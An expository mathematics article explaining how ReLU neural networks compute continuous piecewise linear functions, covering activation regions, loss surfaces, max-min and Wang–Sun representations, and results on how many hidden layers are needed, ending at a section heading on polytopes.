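# ReLU networks as continuous piecewise linear functions: what they can represent and how this shapes their loss surfaces

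## What is a ReLU network, and what is its loss surface?

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates two operations. The first is an affine function, which multiplies the inputs by constants, adds them up and adds one more constant. The second is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function σ(t) = max{0, t}, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and returns another list, often a single score. The constants inside it are its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the outputs match known examples.

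When the parameters are fixed, the network is a function of its input, and its graph is made of finitely many flat pieces. The mismatch between the network's outputs and a fixed set of examples is a function of the parameters. The graph of this function is the loss surface, which is usually curved.

### Neurons and layers

A neuron receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ⋯ + wₙxₙ + b).

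The constants w₁, …, wₙ are the neuron's weights and b is its bias. With a single input, the expression inside the bracket is the straight line wx + b, and changing b moves the point where the line crosses zero. A neuron is on at a given input if the number inside the bracket is positive, and off otherwise.

A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons in it. Writing each neuron's weights as one row of a matrix W, and collecting the biases in a vector b, gives a compact formula for the whole layer: it sends x to σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each coordinate separately. A network with k hidden layers does this k times and finishes with one affine map that has no ReLU after it:

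f(x) = Wₖ₊₁σ(Wₖσ(⋯σ(W₁x + b₁)⋯) + bₖ) + bₖ₊₁.

A layer of width n that receives m numbers has n(m + 1) parameters, since each neuron has m weights and a bias.

Authors count depth differently, which causes confusion when results are compared. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) counts the output layer, so the network above has depth k + 1. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) also counts the input, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 3. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, k.

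### Functions with flat pieces

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, each of the form a₁x₁ + ⋯ + aₙxₙ ≤ d. On the line, the polyhedra are closed intervals, closed half-lines, single points and the line itself. In the plane, they include triangles, strips, half-planes and wedges. A polyhedron is convex and has flat sides, but it can be unbounded.

A function is continuous piecewise linear (CPWL) if finitely many polyhedra cover the input space and the function is affine on each of them. Arora and colleagues point out that this definition implies continuity, because the polyhedra contain their boundaries and so neighbouring formulas must agree wherever their polyhedra meet. The absolute value |x| is CPWL, with one piece on each side of zero. The parabola x² is not CPWL because no stretch of it is straight, and neither is a zigzag that continues forever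 along the whole line, because it would need infinitely many pieces.

The linear pieces of a CPWL function are the maximal connected regions on which it is affine, and its breakpoint set is the set of inputs where its slope changes.

### A tent from three neurons

One small network will serve as a running example:

g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1).

The network has one input, one hidden layer of width 3 and one output, with ten parameters in total. All three hidden neurons have input weight 1. Their biases are 0, −1/2 and −1, so they switch on as x increases past 0, 1/2 and 1. The output weights are 2, −4 and 2, and the output bias is 0.

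| Input | Activation pattern (1 = on, 0 = off) | g(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2x | 2 |
| 1/2 < x ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x | −2 |
| x > 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 − 2x + 2(x − 1) = 0 | 0 |

The graph is a tent over the interval from 0 to 1, with a peak of height 1 at x = 1/2. Its breakpoints are 0, 1/2 and 1. Each slope in the table is the sum of the output weights of the neurons that are on: 2, then 2 − 4, then 2 − 4 + 2.

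In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) called the tent the mirror map and repeatedly composed it with itself to show what deep networks can do with few neurons. He wrote it with two hidden layers, as σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2)). The three-neuron formula above is Yarotsky's.

### Why every ReLU network is CPWL

The calculation in the table works for any number of inputs and layers because a ReLU σ multiplies its input by 1 when the neuron is on and by 0 when it is off. For a whole layer, σ(z) = Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off.

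An activation pattern records the state of every neuron in the network at one input. Consider all the inputs that share a given pattern, and let D₁, …, Dₖ be the corresponding diagonal matrices for the k hidden layers. On this set every σ in the formula for f becomes a fixed matrix, and nothing remains except multiplication and addition of constants. The network collapses to a single affine map,

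f(x) = Ax + c, with A = Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖ⋯D₂W₂D₁W₁,

and the constant term collects what each bias contributes after passing through the later layers:

c = bₖ₊₁ + Wₖ₊₁Dₖbₖ + Wₖ₊₁DₖWₖDₖ₋₁bₖ₋₁ + ⋯ + Wₖ₊₁Dₖ⋯W₂D₁b₁.

Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, derive this form and give a way to read the entries of A. For each pair of input and output coordinates, we take every route between them that passes only through neurons that are on, multiply the weights along each route, and add the products. For the tent on 1/2 < x ≤ 1, the two routes through the first and second neurons have products 1·2 and 1·(−4), so A = −2. The biases of those neurons give c = 0·2 + (−1/2)·(−4) = 2, which recovers the formula 2 − 2x.

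The inputs sharing a pattern form a polyhedron, or nearly one. In the first layer, the number inside each neuron's bracket is an affine function of x, so "this neuron is on" is one linear inequality and "this neuron is off" is the opposite one. Once the first layer's states are fixed, its outputs are affine in x, so the numbers inside the second layer's brackets are too, and each second-layer neuron adds one linear inequality. The same argument applies to every later hidden layer. In a network with N hidden neurons, each activation region is therefore the set of inputs that satisfy N linear inequalities. There are at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite, and every input lies in exactly one of them.

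The inequalities for neurons that are on are strict (greater than zero), whereas polyhedra include their boundaries. But the function f is continuous, because it is a composition of continuous functions, so the formula Ax + c also holds on the boundary of its region. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) make this step in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* for networks without biases, where c vanishes and every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Adding the boundaries turns the regions into finitely many polyhedra that cover the input space, and f is affine on each, so f is CPWL.

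In Telgarsky's version of the tent, the inequality that determines when the second-layer neuron is on depends on the weights of both layers. For x > 1/2, both first-layer neurons are on, and the second-layer neuron receives 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x, so it is on exactly when x < 1. The resulting breakpoint is at x = 1, where no first-layer neuron switches.

Activation regions and linear pieces are not the same thing, though in the tent they happen to coincide. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a three-neuron network for the larger of two numbers:

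max{x₁, x₂} = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, so the slope of the output does not change when an input crosses the line x₂ = 0, even though one of these neurons switches off and the other on. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 0 divide the plane into four activation regions, but the function has only two linear pieces, one on each side of x₁ = x₂. In general, each activation region lies within a single linear piece, which can contain several regions.

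### Equal, or only close

Conversely, every CPWL function can be represented by some ReLU network, and Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are always enough. This representation is exact, meaning that the network equals the function at every input. The better-known universal approximation theorems give a weaker guarantee, that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the set. They don't guarantee equality at any input or limit the error outside the set.

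ReLU networks can approximate x² closely on the interval from 0 to 1, but no network of any depth or width equals it there, because a CPWL function has straight stretches and x² has none. The function x − g(x)/4, where g is the tent function, agrees with x² at 0, 1/2 and 1 and differs from it by at most 1/16 in between. Yarotsky subtracts further, finer zigzags in the same way. After m steps, the result matches x² at the ends of 2ᵐ equal intervals, and the largest error is 2⁻²ᵐ⁻².

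### Input space and parameter space

Let θ be the list of all of a network's weights and biases, and write f_θ(x) for the network's output on input x. Here x is a point in input space, which for the tent is a line, and θ is a point in parameter space, which for the tent's architecture has ten dimensions. The linear pieces, breakpoints and polyhedra described earlier are all in input space. Training moves θ through parameter space, where each point specifies an entire function.

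The two behave differently even in a tiny network such as f(x) = vσ(wx), with one neuron and no biases. For fixed v and w this is a CPWL function of x with at most two pieces. Now fix x = 1 and let the parameters vary. While w is positive the output is the product vw, and the graph of a product is a saddle. Alexandr and Montúfar prove the general statement: as long as the activation pattern at an input stays the same, the output at that input is a polynomial in the parameters, of degree one more than the number of hidden layers, and no parameter appears squared or to any higher power. (The regions of parameter space on which the patterns of a whole data set stay fixed are its cells.)

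The realisation map, which sends θ to f_θ, can also send different parameters to the same function. In the tiny network, v = 4 with w = 1/4 gives 4σ(x/4) = σ(x), and v = 1/4 with w = 4 also gives σ(x), although these two points are far apart in parameter space.

### The loss surface and its minima

Suppose the training data consist of m inputs x₁, …, xₘ with desired outputs y₁, …, yₘ, where each xᵢ is now a complete input and no longer a coordinate. The squared loss of the parameters θ is the average squared error,

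L(θ) = (1/m)[(f_θ(x₁) − y₁)² + ⋯ + (f_θ(xₘ) − yₘ)²].

If the data points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0), the tent passes through all of them, so its parameters have loss 0. Setting the output weights to zero gives the constant function 0, with loss 1/3. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes the tent with two neurons, as σ(2x) − σ(4x − 2), which matches g between 0 and 1 but keeps falling to the right of 1. This function also has loss 0 on these three points, because the loss depends on f_θ only through its values at the data.

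A global minimum is a point in parameter space where the loss is as low as possible. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any other point in some small neighbourhood. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. Training algorithms move through parameter space in small steps, mostly downhill, so one could stop at a spurious local minimum instead of reaching a global one. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the optimisation error of a training algorithm as the gap between the loss it reaches and the infimum of the loss, which is the largest number that the loss never falls below. They use the infimum because the loss may not have a global minimum.

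All of this is visible in the tiny network f(x) = vσ(wx) with a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1. Its loss surface lies over the plane of pairs (v, w):

L(v, w) = (vσ(w) − 1)².

For w > 0 this is (vw − 1)², which is 0 along the curve vw = 1. Every point on this curve is a global minimum, and the network computes the same function, σ(x), at each one. The loss is not convex, because it is about 12.4 at (17/8, 17/8), halfway between the global minima (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4).

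For w < 0, the neuron is off at the data point, so the output is 0 for every v and the loss is 1 on the whole half-plane. Any small enough step from a point there leaves the loss at 1, so every point of the half-plane is, by the definition, a spurious local minimum.

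## Can a ReLU network compute every continuous piecewise linear function?

A ReLU network can compute every continuous piecewise linear function. With a single input, the network is easy to write down. With two or more inputs, one hidden layer is not enough to compute all of these functions, and the construction uses maxima of affine functions.

### One input: a hinge at every bend

Let f be a CPWL function on the line with p pieces, where p is at least 2. Call its slopes m₁, …, mₚ from left to right, and let t₁ < ⋯ < tₚ₋₁ be the p − 1 breakpoints. Start from the affine function that agrees with the leftmost piece. At each breakpoint t, add a multiple of σ(x − t), a hinge that is flat to the left of t and rises with slope 1 to the right. The multiple has to be the change in slope at t:

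f(x) = f(t₁) + m₁(x − t₁) + (m₂ − m₁)σ(x − t₁) + ⋯ + (mₚ − mₚ₋₁)σ(x − tₚ₋₁).

Each hinge changes the slope to the right of its breakpoint and has no effect to the left. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives essentially this formula. For the tent, the slope changes are 2, −4 and 2 and the affine term is zero, so the formula produces the same three-neuron network as before.

The affine term also needs neurons, because m₁(x − t₁) has to pass through the hidden layer. Merging it with the first hinge uses the fewest, giving two neurons that face in opposite directions, −m₁σ(t₁ − x) + m₂σ(x − t₁). The other p − 2 breakpoints take one neuron each, so p neurons are enough. Arora and colleagues prove this bound and also show that a network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1, since each neuron creates at most one breakpoint. If the leftmost or rightmost piece is flat, p − 1 neurons suffice,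 as *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The tent has four pieces and flat ends, so it needs three neurons. The function |x| has two pieces, neither of them flat, and needs both σ(x) and σ(−x).

### Two inputs: bends that stop halfway

A neuron σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) in the first layer bends along the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, by the same amount at every point. Only neurons that bend along the same line can cancel this bend. Their combined bend is also constant along the line, so it is zero either everywhere on the line or nowhere. The breakpoint set of a network with one hidden layer is therefore a union of complete lines.

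Many CPWL functions have bends that stop. For example, max{0, x₁, x₂} bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin: the lower half of the x₂-axis, the left half of the x₁-axis, and the diagonal x₁ = x₂ going up to the right. No network with one hidden layer computes this function, however wide, because the bends of such a network on the plane are full lines. Hertrich and colleagues credit this argument to Mukherjee and Basu. In *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) use the same obstacle to rule out any bump that is zero outside a bounded region, such as a pyramid on a flat plain, because the network's bends would extend to infinity and the bump has none outside that region.

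A second hidden layer is enough for max{0, x₁, x₂}. The larger of two numbers is

max{a, b} = b + σ(a − b),

because σ(a − b) adds the difference if a is larger and adds nothing otherwise. Taking a = x₁ and b = σ(x₂) gives

max{0, x₁, x₂} = σ(x₂) + σ(x₁ − σ(x₂)).

The first hidden layer has to pass σ(x₂) and x₁ to the second. Passing x₁ takes two neurons, because σ(x₁) alone loses the negative values. The second layer can recover x₁ from the two as σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁). So the first layer has three neurons, h₁ = σ(x₂), h₂ = σ(x₁) and h₃ = σ(−x₁). The second layer has two neurons, u₁ = σ(h₂ − h₃ − h₁), which equals σ(x₁ − σ(x₂)), and u₂ = σ(h₁), which equals h₁ because h₁ is never negative. The output is u₁ + u₂.

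| (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (−2, 5) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (−1, −4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half-lines arise in two ways. The neuron u₁ switches on where x₁ = σ(x₂), a line that follows the lower half of the x₂-axis up to the origin and then turns onto the diagonal. The neuron u₂ bends along the whole x₁-axis, but on the right half u₁ is on and contributes −σ(x₂), whose bend cancels the one in u₂, so only the left half remains.

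### The max-min form

Maxima turn out to be all that is needed. Let g₁, …, gₖ be the components of a CPWL function f, meaning the distinct affine functions that f coincides with on some region. The tent has four pieces but only three components, 0, 2x and 2 − 2x, because the zero function appears at both ends. Tarela and Martínez (1999) gave a formula, the max-min or lattice form, that builds any CPWL function from its components:

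f(x) = max over P of ( min over i in S_P of gᵢ(x) ).

Here P runs over finitely many regions and each S_P is a set of components. For the tent, the formula simplifies to max{0, min{2x, 2 − 2x}}.

*Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Ovchinnikov, 2002) gives a short proof. The hyperplanes on which two components are equal (lines, in the plane) divide the domain into regions. Inside each region the order of the components never changes, so f equals a single component throughout. For a region P, let S_P be the set of components that are at least as large as f on P. This set includes the component that equals f on P, so the minimum over S_P equals f on P.

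This minimum never exceeds f on any other region Q, so it cannot make the overall maximum too large. The reason is that some component always lies at or above f on P and at or below f on Q. That component belongs to S_P, so the minimum is at most f on Q. If P and Q share a wall, f has one formula on P and another on Q, the two agree at the wall, and one of them is the required component. Ovchinnikov extends this to regions further apart by induction on the number of hyperplanes that separate them, moving along a straight segment from P to Q. The domain must be convex so that the segment stays inside it, and the whole input space is convex.

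Since min{a, b} = −max{−a, −b}, a ReLU network can compute every minimum and maximum in the formula. It can therefore compute every continuous piecewise linear function f, but the depth of this construction grows with the complexity of f.

### Sums of short maxima

Wang and Sun (2005), in *Generalization of hinging hyperplanes*, found a form in which the length of each maximum depends only on the number of inputs. Every CPWL function on ℝⁿ, the space of lists of n real numbers, is a finite sum

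f(x) = s₁M₁(x) + s₂M₂(x) + ⋯ + s_J M_J(x),

where each sign sⱼ is +1 or −1 and each Mⱼ is the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. They were improving an older model that used maxima of only two affine functions, and these, like networks with one hidden layer, represent only a small part of the CPWL functions once there are two or more inputs.

Their own proof is technical. Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, give a simpler one that starts from the max-min form and removes the minima with the identity

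max{a, min{b, c}} + max{a, b, c} = max{a, b} + max{a, c}.

If b is the smaller of b and c, the first term is max{a, b} and the second is max{a, c}. Moving the second term to the right-hand side expresses the minimum using only maxima. Repeating this step turns f into a signed sum of maxima of components, some of which may have many arguments. Any maximum with n + 2 or more arguments must still be shortened.

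The gradient of an affine function is the list of its n slopes. Given n + 2 or more gradients in n-dimensional space, there are always weights, not all zero, that add up to 0 and make the weighted gradients add up to 0 as well. Put the functions with positive weights in a group T and the others in a group S. After rescaling, the weighted average of the functions in T and that of the functions in S have the same gradient, so they differ by a constant. If the average of S is the larger one, swap the groups. Then at every x,

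max of T ≥ average of T ≥ average of S ≥ min of S.

At any point x, let u be the smallest function in S. Since u does not exceed the largest function in T, adding u to a maximum that already includes all of T, or removing it, does not change the value at x. We now add up the maxima of M ∪ T over all subsets M of S, with a plus sign if M has an even number of members and a minus sign otherwise. Each subset without u pairs with the same subset plus u. The two maxima in a pair are equal at x and have opposite signs, so the total is zero. Only the term with M = S contains all the functions, and solving for it writes the long maximum as a signed sum of shorter ones. We can repeat this until no maximum has more than n + 1 arguments.

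On the tent, the identity for removing minima gives

g(x) = max{0, 2x} + max{0, 2 − 2x} − max{0, 2x, 2 − 2x}.

The last maximum has three arguments, one too many for n = 1. Their slopes are 0, 2 and −2, and the weights −2, 1 and 1 balance them, so S contains only the function 0 and T contains 2x and 2 − 2x. The functions in T average 1, so at least one of them is always above 0, and the function 0 can be dropped. This leaves max{0, 2x} + max{0, 2 − 2x} − max{2x, 2 − 2x}, which at x = 1/2 equals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, as required.

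The number of terms is less predictable. In a two-input example from Koutschan and colleagues, removing the minima left 49 maxima, 40 of which had five or more arguments. The shortening procedure reduced these 49 to 7 maxima with at most three arguments each. In another example, the number of terms rose from 3 to 5.

Wang and Sun suspected that n + 1 could not be lowered. Koutschan and colleagues and Hertrich and colleagues both proved this by showing that max{0, x₁, …, xₙ} is not a linear combination of maxima of n or fewer affine functions. Hertrich and colleagues' proof generalises the picture of complete lines. If a sum of such maxima has any bends inside a given hyperplane, those bends contain a complete line, while the bends of max{0, x₁, …, xₙ} contain none. This limit on sums of maxima does not by itself imply a limit on depth, because a network can do more between its layers than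 take maxima and add them up at the end.

### A knockout tournament

Arora and colleagues combined the Wang–Sun theorem with a network that finds the larger of two numbers in one hidden layer. They used the identity max{a, b} = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, which takes four neurons, but b + σ(a − b) gives the same result with three. To find the largest of four numbers, the first hidden layer computes max{x₁, x₂} and max{x₃, x₄}, using the three-neuron network for each. These two maxima are weighted sums of neuron outputs, so the affine map into the second layer can compute them and their difference. The second layer then uses three more neurons to find the larger maximum, for a total of nine neurons in two hidden layers.

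Finding the largest of eight numbers takes one more round, as in a knockout tournament. In general, finding the largest of N numbers takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. If N is a power of two, it takes 3(N − 1) neurons. If a round has an odd number of values, two neurons carry the unpaired value forward, as they did for x₁ above.

Any CPWL function on ℝⁿ can be written as a Wang–Sun sum, and a network can compute that sum by running one tournament for each maximum in parallel. The first-layer weights absorb the affine functions inside the maxima, and the output layer adds the results with their signs. Each tournament compares at most n + 1 affine functions, and a shorter one can repeat a function so that all of them finish in the same layer. This proves the theorem of Arora and colleagues that every CPWL function on ℝⁿ can be computed by some ReLU network with at most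 ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784, so 10 hidden layers are enough.

This depth is sufficient but, in general, not necessary. For n = 2 and n = 3, it equals two hidden layers, which are necessary because a network with one hidden layer cannot compute max{0, x₁, x₂}. For n ≥ 4, it is three or more, but Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are always enough. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives a two-layer construction for the largest of N numbers, but its bound on the width of the second layer grows faster than exponentially in N.

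### How many neurons?

The theorem of Arora and colleagues gives no bound on the number of neurons when n is 2 or more. Later work bounds it in terms of the complexity of f, which is measured in different ways. One measure is the number of components, k. Another is q, the smallest number of closed convex sets that cover the input space so that f is affine on each. Linear pieces needn't be convex, so there can be fewer of them than q. For instance, max{0, min{x₁, x₂}} is zero on an L-shaped region made of three quadrants. This region is one linear piece, but covering it takes two convex sets. The function has three components, three linear pieces and q = 4.

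He and colleagues gave the first estimate, by counting terms in the derivation above. Let R be the number of regions on which the components keep a fixed order. Removing the minima can produce up to (2ᵏ − 1)ᴿ maxima. Shortening a maximum by one argument can replace it by up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 others, and this may have to happen k − n − 1 times. With at most 10n + 6 neurons per tournament, the total is at most

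(10n + 6)(2ᵏ − 1)ᴿ(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)ᵏ⁻ⁿ⁻¹

for k ≥ n + 1, which is exponential in the product of k and R. For the tent, with n = 1, k = 3 and R = 4, it comes to 16 · 7⁴ · 3 = 115,248 neurons, where three suffice. He and colleagues themselves call the estimate rough.

Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, brought the count down to a quadratic one. Let L = ⌈log₂ q⌉. Every CPWL function with q convex pieces, for any number of inputs, has a network with at most 2L hidden layers and at most

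(3 · 2ᴸ + 2L − 3)q + 3 · 2ᴸ − 2L − 3

hidden neurons. Since 2ᴸ is less than 2q, this is O(q²), meaning at most a constant times q². For the tent it is 57. If k is known too, the count improves to O(kq), with ⌈log₂ q⌉ + ⌈log₂ k⌉ hidden layers. In terms of k alone, the worst case is O(k · k!).

Chen and colleagues use fewer neurons because they skip the Wang–Sun theorem and build the max-min form directly. Their network computes q minima in parallel, each over at most k components, and then takes the maximum of the q results. This avoids expanding the max-min form, which would multiply the number of terms. Finding the minimum or maximum of k values takes fewer than 6k neurons, and the network performs only q + 1 such operations.

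The drawback is that the depth now depends on the function. A function of two inputs with 1,000 convex pieces may get 20 hidden layers, where Arora and colleagues use two. When there are many inputs and few pieces, this bound gives fewer layers than theirs. For example, a single neuron with 1,000 inputs has q = 2, so the bound allows two hidden layers, while the theorem of Arora and colleagues gives 10.

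If the depth has to stay at ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉, the known upper bounds on network size are polynomial in k for each fixed n. Hertrich and colleagues write f as a difference of two convex CPWL functions and apply the shortening procedure to each, which gives a width of O(k^(2n² + 3n + 1)). *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) improves this to O(kⁿ⁺¹) neurons in total, which lowers the exponent from 15 to 3 for two inputs.

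*Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) proves that, in the plane, two hidden layers and O(p) neurons are enough for a function with p pieces, because the function can be written as a signed sum of O(p) maxima of three affine functions. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, showed that k affine components on ℝⁿ can form at most O(kⁿ⁺¹) pieces, and constructed functions for which the exponent approaches n + 1 as k grows. In the plane, the O(p) bound can therefore grow almost as fast as k³.

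## How many hidden layers are needed?

Brunck and colleagues proved in October 2026 that two hidden layers are enough to represent every CPWL function, whatever the number of inputs. Functions of a single input need only one layer, but with two or more inputs, some functions need both. The theorem does not bound the width of the layers.

For five years before that, most partial results had suggested that the necessary depth grows with the number of inputs, like the logarithm in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. Researchers had expected this growth and had proved it for several restricted kinds of network.

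### Why one layer is too few

The argument about complete lines in the plane works for any number of inputs. A neuron σ(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + ⋯ + wₙxₙ, bends by the same amount everywhere along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. The breakpoint set of a network with one hidden layer is therefore a union of whole hyperplanes, so such a network cannot represent max{0, x₁, x₂}, whose breakpoint set consists of three half-lines.

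A ReLU network with one hidden layer also cannot compute MAX_n, the function that returns the largest of n numbers, for any n ≥ 3. If it could, setting all inputs except the first two to zero would give a network with one hidden layer that computes max{0, x₁, x₂}, and no such network exists.

We can also prove by arithmetic that one hidden layer cannot compute max{0, x₁, x₂}. Both this function and MAX_n are positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the inputs by λ > 0 multiplies the output by λ. If a network f computes such a function, then f(λx)/λ = f(x) for every λ > 0. But f(λx)/λ is also the output of the same network with every bias divided by λ. As λ grows, these biases tend to zero, so the network still computes the function when all its biases are zero. With one hidden layer and no biases, f(x) − f(−x) must be a linear function of x, because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t for each neuron.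 For max{0, x₁, x₂}, this difference equals 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but a linear function that equals 1 at the first two points must equal 2 at (1, 1).

### The conjecture of logarithmic depth

The Wang–Sun theorem implies that any depth sufficient for MAX_{n+1} is sufficient for every CPWL function on ℝⁿ, so the question is how many hidden layers a maximum needs. The knockout tournament computes MAX_n with ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, and in 2021 Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network can use fewer. The smallest undecided case was MAX₅, for which the tournament uses three hidden layers.

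The conjecture is true for networks with integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth*, proved a slightly weaker logarithmic bound for weights that are decimal fractions. Hertrich and colleagues had used a computer to rule out two layers for MAX₅ in networks whose neurons can bend only where two of the inputs are equal. This restriction looks natural because MAX₅ itself bends nowhere else. But nobody had found a function that needs more than two layers in an unrestricted network.

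### Five numbers in two layers

Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues (2025), in *Better neural network expressivity*, refuted the conjecture with an explicit formula:

MAX₅(x) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

The nine terms are themselves maxima:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| P₁ | max{2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max{x₁, x₃} + max{x₁, x₄}} |
| P₂ | max{2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max{x₂, x₃} + max{x₂, x₄}} |
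| P₃ | max{2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max{x₃, x₁} + max{x₃, x₂}} |
| P₄ | max{2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max{x₄, x₁} + max{x₄, x₂}} |
| Q | max{2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄} |
| Rᵢⱼ | max{2x₅, xᵢ + xⱼ, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄} |

Each term takes two hidden layers. For P₁, the first layer computes max{2x₅, x₁ + x₂}, max{x₁, x₃} and max{x₁, x₄}. The second layer adds the last two and computes the maximum of that sum and the first.

To check the formula, first suppose x₅ is the largest input. Then 2x₅ is at least as large as the sum of any two inputs, so all nine terms equal 2x₅ and the result is ½(5 − 4)·2x₅ = x₅. Now suppose x₁ is the largest. Then P₁ = 2x₁. In P₂, the sums 2x₂ and x₂ + x₄ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂, so dropping them leaves R₂₃. Similarly, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and R₂₄ = Q. Eight of the nine terms cancel in pairs, leaving ½P₁ = x₁. The other three cases follow by symmetry, because exchanging x₁ with x₂, or x₃ with x₄, or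 the first pair with the second, only reorders the terms.

For example, at (3, 1, 2, 0, 1), the five positive terms are 6, 4, 5, 4 and 4, and the four negative terms are 5, 4, 4 and 4. Half the difference between their sums is 3.

The earlier computer proof does not apply to this formula because the formula's terms bend in places where the maximum does not. For example, Q bends where 2x₅ = x₁ + x₂, even at points where no two inputs are equal, and the other terms cancel this bend.

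Bakaev and colleagues then applied the formula repeatedly to handle longer lists. They took x₅ to be the maximum of all the remaining arguments. The formula then replaces four ordinary arguments with at most one ordinary argument and one compound argument of the form max{a, b} + max{c, d}, so the number of ordinary arguments falls by three. Starting from 29 numbers, nine such replacements leave two ordinary arguments and nine compound ones. The first hidden layer computes the compound ones, leaving 11 numbers. Three more replacements and one more layer reduce these to five, for which two layers are enough. Four layers are therefore enough for 29 numbers, while the tournament needs five. In general, ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers suffice for n ≥ 4. The depth was still logarithmic, but with base 3 instead of 2, and MAX₆ remained open.

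### Twelve numbers by computer

In 2026 Rueß and colleagues, in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, turned the search for such formulas into the solution of linear equations. They fixed in advance the building blocks that a formula could contain:

max{a sum of k pairwise maxima, another sum of k pairwise maxima}.

Each pairwise maximum has the form max{xᵢ, xⱼ}, where i and j may coincide. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima and the second compares the two sums, so a network with two hidden layers can compute any weighted sum of blocks. The unknowns are the weights of the blocks.

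Equality has to hold at infinitely many inputs, but the symmetry of the maximum makes the problem finite. Since MAX_n does not depend on the order of its inputs, Rueß and colleagues summed each block over all n! reorderings of the inputs, which makes it symmetric too. Two symmetric functions are equal everywhere if they are equal on sorted inputs, where x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ ⋯ ≤ xₙ. On these inputs, every pairwise maximum is the number with the larger index. For instance, max{x₁, x₄} + max{x₂, x₃} becomes x₄ + x₃. The maximum of two such sums is then the maximum of two linear functions, u and v, which equals u + σ(v − u). The formula is correct if all the ReLU terms cancel and the linear terms add up to xₙ, and both conditions are linear equations in the weights.

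For n = 5, symmetrisation left 131 candidate blocks, and a solution used three of them. For n = 6, four blocks were enough. For n = 12, with five maxima in each sum, the solution used 16,536 of 12,337,637 candidates. A separate program checked all the solutions in exact rational arithmetic. The case n = 13 was too large for the available computers. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two layers suffice for every n.

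In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026), Wang and Basu independently searched among the same kind of blocks and found different formulas for five to eight inputs. When they reported this in August 2026, Rueß and colleagues had reached ten inputs, and a later version of the Rueß paper reached twelve. For six inputs, Myrisiotis's *A Hand-Checkable Proof …* (2026) gives a network with hidden widths 17 and 41 and no biases, along with a proof that a person can check by hand.

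The network for twelve numbers also saves layers for longer lists. If we divided 72 numbers into twelve groups of six and fed the group maxima into the network, its first layer would only compare pairs of these maxima. Each comparison gives the maximum of the twelve numbers in two groups, which another copy of the network can compute directly from those numbers in two layers. Replacing the first layer with these copies therefore adds one layer and multiplies the number of inputs by six. The table gives the largest n for which each construction computes MAX_n.

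| Hidden layers | Arora and colleagues | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Larger searches could have improved the base of the logarithm further, but no finite number of solved cases would have removed the logarithm. Removing it required a geometric argument that holds for all n.

### Functions as polytopes

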